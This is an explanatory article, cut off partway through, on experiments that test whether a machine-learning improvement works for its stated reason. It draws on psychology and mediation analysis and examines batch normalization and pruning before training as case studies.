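# Experiments that test the stated mechanism behind a machine-learning improvement

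## What a performance gain shows, and what a claim about its cause adds

A mechanism test is an experiment that checks whether a modification improves a machine-learning model for the reason its proposers give. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers who modify a model or its training, for example by adding a layer or rewording the prompt, usually report a higher score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) and explain why the modification helps. The score is evidence that the modification helps, but it is much weaker evidence for the explanation, because several explanations usually fit the same score. Psychologists and political scientists face the same problem when they study how a treatment changes people's behaviour, and they have a large literature on experiments that address it.

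In an invented example, a team trains an image classifier on photographs, 10 percent of which have wrong labels. The team then adds a filter that discards photographs with doubtful labels before training, and accuracy rises from 70 to 74 percent. The team writes that the filter helps because it leaves fewer wrong labels in the training data. This explanation makes two claims, that the filter raises accuracy and that it does so by lowering the share of wrong labels. Here the filter is the *change*, accuracy is the *outcome*, and the share of wrong labels is the *intermediate quantity*, or M, a measurable quantity through which the change is said to affect the outcome. A *mechanism claim* states that the change improves the outcome because it alters M.

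The 4-point gain supports only the claim that the filter raises accuracy, because the filter does more than remove mislabelled photographs, and any of its other effects could have produced the gain. It shrinks the training set, so the classifier sees each remaining photograph more often in the same training time. It probably also discards many photographs that are hard rather than mislabelled, and it may discard more cats than dogs.

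Even the claim that a change raises the score can be wrong. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) cites work by Melis and colleagues on a series of published gains in language modelling. The original papers credited new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning of the training settings. An older design did best once it received the same tuning.

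### What an ablation can show

Researchers usually probe a gain with an *ablation*, in which they remove or replace a component and measure the outcome again. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2026) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and classed 41 percent as removals and 59 percent as modifications. It also found that 48 percent of submissions between 2023 and 2025 to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, received at least one review that mentioned ablation.

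If the team removes the filter, accuracy falls from 74 to 70, which only repeats the comparison it made when it added the filter. An ablation adds information when a change has several parts. If the team had introduced the filter together with a new learning-rate schedule, removing each in turn would show which one produces the gain. It would not show what the filter changes in training to raise accuracy. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) makes the same distinction for the internal parts of neural networks, where ablation measures how much components matter causally but not the causal relations between them.

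Replacing a component can be more informative than removing it, if the replacement distinguishes between the rival explanations. A *placebo control* keeps the form of the change and the resources it uses but lacks the ingredient said to matter. In this case, the control is a filter that discards the same number of photographs at random. Random discarding leaves the share of wrong labels at 10 percent, so if accuracy still reaches 74, that is strong evidence against the team's explanation. If accuracy stays at 70, the smaller training set is not the cause of the gain, but the removal of hard photographs or a change in the balance of categories could still be.

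Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". Their larger complaint is that papers often present speculation "in the guise of explanations", which later authors repeat as fact. Their example is batch normalization, a layer that rescales the inputs of a network's layers to a standard mean and spread. The 2015 paper that introduced it credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in a layer's inputs as the layers before it change. The paper did not specify how to measure this drift, so Lipton and Steinhardt object that readers could not tell whether the explanation was true. A later paper nevertheless described internal covariate shift as a well-known problem. They suspect that papers present speculation this way partly because of an attitude that strong results excuse weak arguments.

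Lipton and Steinhardt also discuss a reasonable argument for publishing a gain before its cause is known. The paper behind the breakthrough in image classification on the ImageNet dataset combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. But the results were so large and the experiments so expensive that waiting would perhaps have done the field more harm than good. A team can use a filter without knowing why it works. The explanation matters when someone acts on it, for instance by designing a better filter or deciding which datasets need one. Lipton and Steinhardt therefore suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on their explanation to make predictions or to get a system working.

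### Four predictions

A mechanism claim has the form of a chain: the change alters M, and M alters the outcome. Four predictions follow from it.

1. The change moves M.
2. Breaking M while the change stays in place removes the gain.
3. Supplying M by another route, without the change, reproduces the gain.
4. The gain disappears in settings where M cannot matter.

To check that the filter moves M, the team can ask experts to re-examine a sample of labels before and after filtering. If the share of wrong labels is still 10 percent, the team's explanation is wrong as stated. If the share has dropped to 4 percent, the filter does move M, but the team still hasn't shown that the change in M improves performance. The filter could help by discarding hard photographs, with cleaner labels as a by-product. The check also requires the team to define a measure of M, which Lipton and Steinhardt found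 missing in the case of internal covariate shift.

A *breaking intervention* keeps the change but destroys the mechanism it is said to work through. For example, the team could run the filter and then corrupt labels at random until 20 percent are wrong. If the gain survives, it did not depend on cleaner labels. Losing the gain would support the claim, but the corruption may have done some other damage, or the filter may need clean labels to work even though it improves performance in some other way.

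Psychologists have used this design for decades. *Establishing a Causal Chain* (Spencer, Zanna and Fong, 2005) describes a 1974 experiment by Zanna and Cooper on cognitive dissonance. According to this theory, people who freely argue against their own opinion feel an unpleasant arousal and shift the opinion to relieve it. Participants took an inert pill and then wrote an essay against their own opinion, with either much or little choice about writing it. When the experimenters gave no warning of side effects, only the participants with much choice shifted their opinions. When the experimenters said the pill would make people tense, participants could attribute their arousal to the pill, and the difference between the groups disappeared. When the experimenters said the pill would calm people, the opinions of participants with much choice shifted especially far. This last result is harder to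 explain as general disruption, because a manipulation that merely confused people should not strengthen the effect.

A *supplying intervention* produces the claimed mechanism without the change. In the filter example, experts would correct labels in the full dataset until only 4 percent are wrong, without removing any photographs. If accuracy stays at 70, cleaner labels are not enough to produce the gain, though they might still contribute in combination with something else the filter does. If accuracy reaches 74, cleaner labels can produce a gain of that size, though the filter could still have reached the same score in another way. Ablation cannot replace this test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary, and transplanting internal activity from one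 run into another as a test of whether it is sufficient.

Spencer and colleagues also give an example of supplying M in an experiment with people. Word, Zanna and Cooper first observed that white interviewers behaved more distantly towards Black applicants than towards white ones. In a second study, they trained interviewers to treat white applicants in either the more distant or the less distant manner, and the applicants treated more distantly did worse. The experimenters had produced M, the distant manner proposed as the cause of poor interviews, without varying the applicants' race.

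The remaining prediction concerns a *predicted failure case*, a setting named in advance where the change should stop helping if the mechanism claim is true. If experts have verified every label in a dataset, the filter has no wrong labels to remove and should add nothing. If it still adds 4 points, something other than removing wrong labels is producing the gain, at least on that dataset. If it adds nothing, the result fits the explanation, but verified datasets may differ in other ways. They may be easier, for instance, which would leave the baseline little room to improve. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms*, a guide for social scientists, gives a similar example. If hot weather leads to violence through the body's response to heat, climate shocks should produce conflict only where it is already quite warm. Researchers have to record the setting before the experiment, because afterwards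 it is easy to find a reason why M did not matter in whichever setting showed no gain.

### The two-by-two design

A disturbance that breaks the stated mechanism may also harm the system in unrelated ways. A *disturbance control* checks for this by applying the same disturbance to the system without the change. The experiment then has four systems, with the change on or off and the mechanism intact or broken. For example, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) added noise to networks with batch normalization and to a network without it. The network without batch normalization then failed to train at all.

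In the filter example, the team corrupts labels in both the filtered and the unfiltered dataset until 20 percent of the labels in each are wrong. If the team instead added errors to a tenth of the labels in each dataset, roughly 14 percent would be wrong in the filtered data and 19 percent in the unfiltered data. The filtered data would still be cleaner, so cleaner labels could still explain any remaining gain.

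All the numbers in the following table are invented. Every row has the same undisturbed scores, 70 for the baseline and 74 for the changed system.

| Baseline, disturbed | Changed system, disturbed | Gain under disturbance | Share of the 4-point gain that survives | Share that seems to survive if the comparison is with the undisturbed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 73 | 4 | all | three quarters |
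| 69.5 | 70.5 | 1 | a quarter | an eighth |
| 66 | 70 | 4 | all | none |
| 73 | 74 | 1 | a quarter | all |

If the scores are 69 and 73, the disturbance lowers each system's score by one point and the four-point gain is unchanged. A team that skipped the disturbance control would see only the fall from 74 to 73 and wrongly conclude that a quarter of the gain came from M, when none of it did. If the scores are 69.5 and 70.5, the gain shrinks from four points to one, as we would expect if most of it came from M.

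Without the control, a team can draw the wrong conclusion about the mechanism. In the row with 66 and 70, the disturbance lowers both systems' scores by 4 points. A team without the control would see only that the changed system fell exactly to the baseline, and would credit a mechanism that contributes nothing. In the last row, the disturbance happens to help the baseline, as random noise sometimes does by keeping a network from memorizing its training examples. The changed system's score stays the same, so a team without the control would reject a mechanism that accounts for most of the gain.

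Even with all four systems, the test has two practical limits. First, a disturbance that reduces both systems to guessing removes any gain, whatever its source, so the test is informative only if at least one of them can still learn. Second, scores vary by chance from run to run. If each score has a standard error of half a point, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of one point. That is small enough to distinguish a surviving gain of 4 points from a gain of 1 point, but not from a gain of 3.

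### What the arithmetic assumes

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, give a formal version of the problem. Let Y(t, m) be the outcome with the change on (t = 1) or off (t = 0) and with the intermediate quantity at the value m. Let M(t) be the value that the intermediate quantity takes of its own accord under t. The total effect of the change is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), and it is the sum of two parts:

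- the indirect effect, which runs through M: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))
- the direct effect, which covers every other route: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Both parts contain Y(1, M(0)), which no ordinary run of the system produces. In the example, it is the accuracy of a classifier trained on filtered data in which 10 percent of the labels are still wrong. A breaking intervention is an attempt to build a system that produces this value.

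The two-by-two design instead sets M to a common value m in both systems, so the gain under disturbance is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m). This equals the direct effect if a given shift in M has the same effect on the outcome with or without the change. Imai and colleagues call this the no-interaction assumption, and their result requires it to hold for each unit in the experiment, not just on average.

The assumption can easily fail. Suppose the filter helps by discarding hard photographs, and that discarding them is useful only when most labels are right. Corrupting the labels then eliminates the gain. The filter also lowers the share of wrong labels, so the first two predictions succeed even though the mechanism claim is false. The other two predictions would fail, because correcting labels without the filter would leave accuracy at 70, and the filter would still help on a dataset with verified labels.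 This is the main reason to test more than one prediction.

Imai and colleagues discuss a real case with the same structure. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in a region at the front of the brain while people decided whether to accept fair or unfair offers of money. The pulses had a larger effect on responses to unfair offers. This is evidence that the region's activity and the fairness of the offer interact in producing the decision, but it does not establish that unfairness leads to rejection by changing activity in that region.

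Researchers also disagree about whether testing each link separately is enough to show that a change affects the outcome through M. Spencer and colleagues recommend separate experiments, one showing that the change moves M and another showing that M moves the outcome, whenever M is easy to measure and manipulate. Imai and colleagues answer that proving both links is not enough if the effects differ from case to case. Suppose that on half of a set of tasks, the change raises M by 3 units and each unit of M lowers the score by 1 point. On the other half, the change lowers M by 1 unit and each unit of M raises the score by 3 points. On average, the change raises M by 1 unit and each unit of M raises the score by 1 point, yet the effect through M is a loss of 3 points on every task. The objection is sound, but it matters most when researchers test the links on different subjects, and researchers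 working with neural networks can test both links on the same tasks.

Networks have a further advantage over people here. One design that Imai and colleagues propose exposes each subject to both conditions in turn and, the second time, holds M at the value it took the first time. With people, this works only if exposure to the first condition doesn't change how they respond to the second. A researcher can prevent such carryover in a network by restarting it from the same initial parameters, but restarting doesn't provide a clean way to hold M fixed.

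### Why a correlation is weak evidence

Measuring M takes less work than manipulating it, and many explanations rest on observing that M and the outcome change together. In psychology, a 1986 paper by Baron and Kenny turned this into a standard statistical procedure. Researchers randomize the treatment, record M and the outcome, and estimate how much of the treatment's effect M accounts for. Spencer and colleagues point out that the link between M and the outcome is still a correlation even though the treatment was randomized, so some third factor may cause both.

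Imai and colleagues show that when M and the outcome each take two values, randomizing only the treatment always leaves zero inside the range of possible indirect effects, so researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether the effect through M is positive or negative. To learn more, they must assume that M is as good as random among subjects with the same treatment and recorded background. Imai and colleagues discuss a study by Brader and colleagues in which a negative news story with a picture of a Latino immigrant raised both readers' anxiety and their opposition to immigration. The anxiety may have caused the opposition, but an insecure job could also make a reader both more anxious and more opposed.

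Training a network produces many correlations of this kind, because many quantities rise or fall steadily as training proceeds and accuracy rises. Comparing across datasets is not much safer, because large, hastily labelled datasets may contain more wrong labels and also benefit more from almost any change. M may also be so close to the outcome that the two correlate almost automatically, a problem that Spencer and colleagues describe for psychological measures. The claim "The change raises accuracy because it lowers the error on the training examples" may have this problem.

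Spencer and colleagues would use the correlational design only when M is easy to measure and hard to manipulate. If M is easy to manipulate but hard to measure, they prefer to disrupt the process and see whether the effect disappears. If M is hard both to measure and to manipulate, they expect no design to work. Researchers can record and overwrite a network's internal numbers at will, so for many mechanism claims in machine learning they have little excuse for stopping at a correlation. They have a better excuse when the claim is about something like "reasoning", which has no agreed measure.

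### Interventions that hit more than M

Imai and colleagues write that manipulating M yields information about the mechanism only if the manipulation affects the outcome solely through M, and a given value of M has the same effect whether it arises naturally or the experimenter imposes it. Random label corruption probably violates the second condition. Paid workers confuse huskies with wolves, whereas random corruption can label a husky as a teapot, and a classifier may cope quite differently with the two kinds of error. The 20 percent that the team imposes is then a different quantity from the 10 percent that it measured. *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) concludes that inference about intermediate variables is far harder than earlier work had suggested, even with experiments, and calls for a programme of experiments designed to study them.

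Researchers seldom state the assumption. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers that explain neural networks' behaviour by their internal parts. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, and none included a test that Lin and Liu judged capable of falsifying those claims. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts can't be generalised to the whole field.

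The disturbance control removes side effects that are equal in both systems. It does not remove extra damage to the changed system, which might occur if the filter had left so few photographs that each label counted for more. To account for that damage, researchers need a second disturbance of similar size and kind that leaves M alone. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how similar it has to be. The paper tests whether a language model that explains its own answer reuses the information that led to the answer. The experiments planted a known cause, a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the internal activity that encoded which option the sentence named. Intervening along this direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry. But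 when the same procedure was fitted to scrambled labels, it produced a direction that had no information about the planted sentence and still reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failed control only that the causal role of the information is "not established", since the information could act through a pathway that the intervention did not affect. Similarly, a gain that survives in the two-by-two design is evidence against M only as the team measured it and at the strength at which the team disturbed it. A proposer can always reply that the true M is some other version of the quantity, but then has to name that version and test it against the same four predictions.

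## Batch normalization: putting back the instability it was said to remove

A neural network passes data through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which training adjusts, and each number the layer computes is the value of one *unit*. The *loss* measures the network's error. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, calculates the *gradient* (how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight) and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate* sets how far they move.

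A batch normalization layer takes the values x of one unit across the batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) defined internal covariate shift as the change in the distribution of a network's internal values "due to the change in network parameters during training". Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that this shift forces later layers to readjust, because their inputs come from earlier layers. In networks built from sigmoids, S-shaped functions that are nearly flat at both ends, the shift can also push units onto the flat parts, where the gradient almost vanishes and learning slows.

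Batch normalization made training much faster. The image classifier Inception took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet. It took 13.3 million with batch normalization, and 2.1 million when the learning rate was also raised fivefold and several other modifications were made. There was much less direct evidence for the mechanism. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small sigmoid network to recognise handwritten digits and plotted the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the inputs to one typical unit. The percentiles varied less during training with batch normalization. This supports the prediction that batch normalization changes M, but only for one unit in one network, and it doesn't show whether M matters.

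Ioffe and Szegedy also wrote that they had verified that reducing the shift lets deep sigmoid networks train. A sigmoid version of Inception reached 69.8 percent accuracy with batch normalization and stayed at chance without it. But this is another performance gain, and it doesn't show that reducing the shift was the cause, because batch normalization did more to the network than stabilize the distribution.

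### The noise experiment

Santurkar and colleagues put the instability back in an experiment with a VGG-style network, a standard design for image classification, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained for 15,000 steps with batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1. The network with batch normalization reached 83 percent accuracy on test images, compared with 80 percent for the plain network, and learned the training images faster.

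The third arm of the experiment was a network with batch normalization and added noise. At every step, the procedure drew a new shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new scale between 1 and 1.25 for each unit, and varied both slightly from example to example. It then multiplied the normalized value by the scale and added the shift. If the learned γ and β are near 1 and 0, a unit's values have a standard deviation of about 1 before the noise, and the noise moves their mean by an average of a third of a standard deviation from one step to the next.

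The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and both trained much better than the plain network. Santurkar and colleagues also confirmed that the means and variances of the noisy network's units changed more from step to step than those of the plain network. The noisy network trained better despite this greater instability, which is very hard to reconcile with the claim that the gain comes from stable means and variances. The plain network failed to train under the same noise, so in the two-by-two design the gain from normalization was even larger with the noise than without it.

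The result is imprecise because the paper plots a curve for the noisy arm but doesn't give its final accuracy. The whole gain in test accuracy is 3 points, so a one-point loss would be a third of it but might be hard to see on the curve. The comparison also concerns how fast the networks learn their training images, so it does little to explain why batch normalization improves accuracy on new ones. Santurkar and colleagues left out residual networks, in which shortcuts carry data past some layers, because the shortcuts seem to bring some of the same benefits as batch normalization. They report that preliminary experiments on other architectures gave similar results.

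Even before adding noise, they had found little difference in stability between the plain and the normalized network. If that is right, batch normalization barely changes M in this network, and the first step of the claimed mechanism fails. But they judged this by eye from plots of a few units. In a report that NeurIPS (2018) later published, a referee of the accepted paper called this part of the evidence too qualitative and noted that nobody had measured how fast the means and variances changed.

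### Whether the noise restored the right kind of shift

Ioffe and Szegedy defined the shift as one caused by changes in the network's own weights, whereas the noise comes from a random number generator. Each draw is independent of the last, and the shifts it causes average out to zero over many steps, so a layer can learn weights that work across the whole range of draws and then no longer need to readjust. Weight updates, by contrast, may push a unit's distribution in the same direction for thousands of steps, and that drift would force later layers to keep adapting.

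This objection has some force, but less than it first seems to. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that a layer benefits when the distribution of its inputs stays fixed over time, whatever might cause it to change, and their plot tracked the same kind of stability that the noise destroys. Anyone who accepts that plot as evidence should also accept the noise experiment, which counts against their account. A closer test would record the mean and spread of every unit in a plain network as it trains, then impose that record, step by step, on the outputs of the normalization layers, so that the normalized network undergoes real drift instead of random jumps. The test would also be worth running on a sigmoid network, since the 2015 explanation relied partly on the flat ends of the sigmoid.

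A more serious problem is that batch normalization partly undoes the noise. Suppose the noise adds 0.4 to a unit's value for every image in the batch. The next layer multiplies this by its weights, which shifts each of its own units by the same amount for every image. The next normalization layer subtracts the batch mean, which removes the shift. This cancellation is exact if nothing nonlinear lies in between, but only approximate in a VGG network. Every layer still receives inputs with new noise, but the noise does not build up from layer to layer as it can in the plain network.

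The experiment is therefore good evidence that a layer can learn from inputs whose distribution keeps changing abruptly. But shifts may still do harm when they accumulate over many layers, and batch normalization may help by stopping that accumulation. The plain network's failure under noise fits this explanation. However, nothing fixes the spread of a plain network's units, so it may instead have failed because a shift of 0.5 was far larger relative to its signals than in the normalized network. Scaling the noise to each unit's own spread would help to separate the two explanations.

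Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, observed such accumulation directly. They examined the update at which training broke down in a 110-layer residual network without batch normalization. The means and variances of its units were orders of magnitude larger in the late layers than in the early ones. Batch normalization prevents this by resetting every layer to a standard mean and variance. One could call this growth a form of internal covariate shift, since a change in the weights causes it, but it is sudden, unlike the slow drift that later layers supposedly had to adapt to.

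### Measuring the shift through gradients

Santurkar and colleagues expected the reply that they had attacked too narrow a version of the shift, so they also measured a broader one. Their measure tracks how much a layer has to readjust when the layers before it change:

1. Compute the gradient G for the weights of layer i on the current batch.
2. Move only the layers before i to the weights they will have after the training step.
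3. Compute the gradient for layer i again on the same batch, and call it G′.
4. Take the length of the difference, ‖G − G′‖, as the internal covariate shift of layer i at that step.

They also recorded the cosine of the angle between G and G′, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The procedure holds the batch and the layer's own weights fixed, so any difference between G and G′ must come from the change in the earlier layers.

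If the 2015 account were right in this broader sense, batch normalization should bring G and G′ closer together. In the VGG network, it left the shift about the same or made it worse. The difference was larger in a 25-layer linear network trained on synthetic data, using all 1,000 examples at every step. This network had almost no shift throughout training without batch normalization. Adding it made G and G′ nearly uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

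Another NeurIPS referee objected to the change of definition. The referee wrote that a reduction in shift, in the original sense, seems to follow from the mechanics of the layer, so it is strange to conclude from a different measure that batch normalization does not reduce it. The point about wording is fair, because the gradient measure can't show that batch normalization leaves distributions no more stable. But the 2015 reasoning was that unstable distributions matter because later layers have to readjust, and the gradient measure tests that part of the reasoning more directly than percentiles do.

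These disputes are possible because, as Lipton and Steinhardt complained, the 2015 paper never specified how to measure the shift. It doesn't say whether to compare the distribution of one unit or of a whole layer, or over how many steps. Ioffe and Szegedy noted that the joint distribution of the normalized values can still change during training, even with every mean and variance fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says they "presumably" meant something like a change in the distribution of variables over the course of training. Researchers have measured the shift under two definitions, and the results under both count against the paper's explanation.

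Some researchers still accept this account. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) lists as part of the evidence for it that a batch normalization layer improves a network wherever it is placed. But almost any explanation of the layer's success would predict that. A strong defence would need to show that a normalization method loses the gain when it lets the distributions drift but keeps the other known effects of batch normalization.

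Santurkar and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result. Instead of dividing by the standard deviation, they divided by an ℓp norm, with p = 1, 2 or ∞. These methods don't control the variance, and the distributions shifted more than in a network without normalization. The networks still trained about as well as with batch normalization, and in the purely linear network the p = 1 version trained better.

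### The smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues claim that batch normalization helps by smoothing the *loss surface* (the loss as a function of the weights), not by reducing the shift. On a rough surface, the gradient is a poor guide to how the loss changes a little further on, so training has to take small steps. They claim that smoothing the surface keeps the gradient reliable over longer steps.

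To check this, they paused at points along the training run, moved various distances along the gradient and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. The loss varied much less in the normalized network, and early in training the gradient changed less by a factor of almost a hundred. They also proved a bound for a single normalization layer. Let L be the loss without the layer and L̂ the loss with it. Take gradients with respect to one unit's outputs over a batch of m examples, write ŷ for the normalized outputs and **1** for a vector of ones. Then

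‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · ( ‖∇L‖² − ⟨**1**, ∇L⟩²/m − ⟨∇L, ŷ⟩²/m )

Neither of the two subtracted terms can be negative, so they never raise the bound. They correspond to the parts of the gradient that would move all the outputs together or stretch them all in proportion, and normalization cancels both. But if a unit's spread σ is smaller than its learned scale γ, the factor γ²/σ² exceeds 1 and can allow a steeper surface than the network has without normalization. Santurkar and colleagues say that σ tends to be large in practice. The theorem compares two networks with identical weights at one moment and holds γ and β constant, so it does not describe a whole training run.

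The measurements and the theorem both support the claim that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother, but neither tests whether the smoothness produces the gain. To test internal covariate shift, the researchers kept the layer and put the shift back. They ran no comparable test for smoothness, such as roughening the surface of a normalized network to see whether the gain disappeared, or smoothing the surface of a plain network by an unrelated method to see whether the gain appeared. The referee who had called the evidence on shift too qualitative also asked for an explicit link between smoothness and successful optimization.

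The ℓp methods don't provide that link. They smooth the surface and help training, but they are so similar to batch normalization that they probably share most of its other effects. Measuring the smoothness of the noisy network's surface would have been an easy test, but the paper does not report it. If that surface had turned out to be as rough as the plain network's, the new explanation would have faced the same objection as the old one.

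The size of the gradients also complicates the measurements. Bjorck and colleagues found that gradients at the start of training were almost a hundred times larger in their plain network than in the normalized one. When a large gradient turns by ten degrees, it changes by a greater length than a small one does, so part of the apparent difference in reliability may only reflect size. The two factors of a hundred come from different networks, though, and may have little to do with each other. Santurkar and colleagues also report a measure that divides the change in the gradient by the distance moved, which partly corrects for size, and the normalized network did better on it too. But they had also found that the gradients of the normalized linear network were almost uncorrelated before and after an update to earlier layers, and they do not discuss how this fits with the claim that normalization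 makes gradients more predictable.

Later work has mostly treated smoothness as the leading explanation, but not as settled. *Dive into Deep Learning* says the original account "seems not to be a valid explanation". It offers the smoother surface as an intuition and warns against confusing such intuitions with established fact. Peng, Yu and Yu (2024) reopened the question in *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond*, taking smoothness as the explanation that recent studies suggest. Some applied work gives both explanations. *A systematic benchmarking of deep transfer learning architectures and optimization strategies*, on detecting COVID-19 in ultrasound images, lists a smoother objective and a smaller covariate shift as advantages of the layer.

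### Holding the learning rate fixed

Bjorck and colleagues tested a different intermediate quantity, the highest learning rate at which a network can train. Their 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 with batch normalization. Without normalization, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took roughly 2,400 passes through the data instead of 165. The normalized network was also more accurate. When they trained it at 0.0001 too, it did no better than the unnormalized one. At 0.003, its results fell between those at 0.0001 and 0.1.

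This is a breaking intervention with an unusually unambiguous M. The experimenter sets the learning rate directly, so there is no doubt that the experiment changed the intended quantity. However, 0.0001 may be so low that it hides any other advantage the layer has. The result also does not carry over to every network. Santurkar and colleagues trained plain and normalized VGG networks at the same default rate of 0.1, and the normalized one was still ahead by 3 points. Higher learning rates probably account for most of the gain in very deep networks, which can't use them without batch normalization, and for less of it in shallower ones.

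The two 2018 explanations are compatible, because a smoother loss surface is one reason a network might tolerate larger steps. Bjorck and colleagues favour a more specific reason, which is that batch normalization resets each layer and so keeps activity from exploding. They therefore predicted that the resetting would fail if the layer updated its mean and variance only on every other batch. It did fail, and high learning rates stopped working.

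Bjorck and colleagues also trained a network with a single normalization layer, placed after the last residual block. It could be trained at learning rates up to 0.03 and reached 90.1 percent accuracy, about two thirds of the full improvement. They used this result to argue that much of the trouble in plain networks comes from oversized outputs at the top. The result also counts against the 2015 account, because most of the gain appeared even though none of the layers below the last block were normalized.

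## Pruning before training: shuffling which connections are removed

*Pruning* removes connections from a neural network by fixing their weights at zero. Many trained networks can lose most of their connections with little loss of accuracy, and they then need less computation to run. Pruning a network before training could reduce the computation needed for training too, and researchers proposed several rules for doing this between 2018 and 2020. Each rule scores every connection in the untrained network and uses the scores to remove a chosen share of the connections, called the *sparsity*. The smaller network then trains as usual.

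Rules for pruning before training give better results than deleting the same number of connections at random. Their proposers attributed this advantage to the particular connections the rules keep. This claim is easier to test in isolation than the one about batch normalization, because the experimenter can shuffle which connections a rule removes instead of injecting noise.

### Three scores

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, attached an imaginary switch c to each connection, so that its weight w becomes c · w, with c equal to 1. Turning off each switch in turn would show how much each connection affects the loss L, but it would take a separate pass through the data for every connection, and networks often have millions. SNIP instead calculates the derivative with respect to all the switches at once:

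SNIP score = |∂L/∂c| = |w · ∂L/∂w|

The rule deletes the connections with the lowest scores. Lee and colleagues reasoned that a high-scoring connection considerably affects the loss, either raising or lowering it, and must be kept so that the network can learn through it. They also claimed that the surviving connections are relevant to the task.

Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, objected that an untrained network does no better than chance, so there is little reason to preserve its loss. They wanted to preserve *gradient flow*, the squared length of the gradient g, because a small training step lowers the loss by more when the gradient is longer. Their rule, GraSP, estimates how deleting a connection would change the gradient flow:

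GraSP score = −w · (Hg)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient for each weight depends on the other weights, and (Hg) is the entry for the connection being scored. A positive score means that deleting the connection should increase gradient flow, so GraSP deletes the connections with the highest scores.

SynFlow, the rule that Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, uses no training data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds the network an input made up entirely of ones, and adds up the outputs to get R:

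SynFlow score = |w · ∂R/∂w|

SynFlow scores each connection by the total strength of all the paths from input to output that use it, where a path's strength is the product of the absolute weights along it. It deletes the lowest-scoring connections over 100 rounds and recalculates the scores after each round. It is designed to keep as much total strength as possible and to prevent *layer collapse*, in which a pruning rule deletes a whole layer and the network can no longer train.

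### Shuffling within each layer

Two groups tested these explanations independently. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) examined all three rules, and *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined SNIP and GraSP. Each rule produces a *mask*, which has a 1 for each connection it keeps and a 0 for each one it deletes. Both groups shuffled the mask at random within each layer and then trained the network. Each layer lost as many connections as under the original mask, but the scores no longer determined which ones.

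In the following invented example, a rule deletes half the connections of a network with two layers, starting with the lowest scores.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 12, 3, 9, 10 | 4, 11, 1, 7, 6, 2, 8, 5 |
| Mask from the scores | 1 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
| One possible shuffled mask | 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Inverted mask | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 |

The rule keeps three of the four connections in layer 1 and three of the eight in layer 2. There are 224 masks with those counts, and shuffling picks one of them at random. The shuffled mask in the table removes the connection that scored 11 and keeps the one that scored 2. If the network trains to the same accuracy with the shuffled mask, the twelve scores contributed only the fraction of connections to keep in each layer, 3/4 and 3/8. Random pruning across the whole network would instead keep about half of each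 layer.

Shuffling the mask changes which connections are removed within each layer but keeps the number removed the same, so a change in accuracy cannot come from a change in sparsity. The control for disturbance from the shuffling itself is also trivial, since shuffling a random mask produces another random mask.

Frankle and colleagues also ran two other tests. In *reinitialization*, they kept the mask but drew new random starting weights, so the scores no longer described the network being trained. In *score inversion*, they deleted the connections the rule ranked most important and kept the rest. Inversion is harder to interpret than shuffling because it also changes the proportion of connections kept in each layer. In the example, it keeps one connection in layer 1 and five in layer 2.

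### The effect on accuracy

Frankle and colleagues trained four image classifiers, two on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20 and VGG-16), one on TinyImageNet (ResNet-18) and one on ImageNet (ResNet-50). They focused on sparsities at which pruning after training does not reduce accuracy, which go up to 73.8 percent for ResNet-20, 93.1 percent for VGG-16, 96.5 percent for ResNet-18 and 67.2 percent for ResNet-50.

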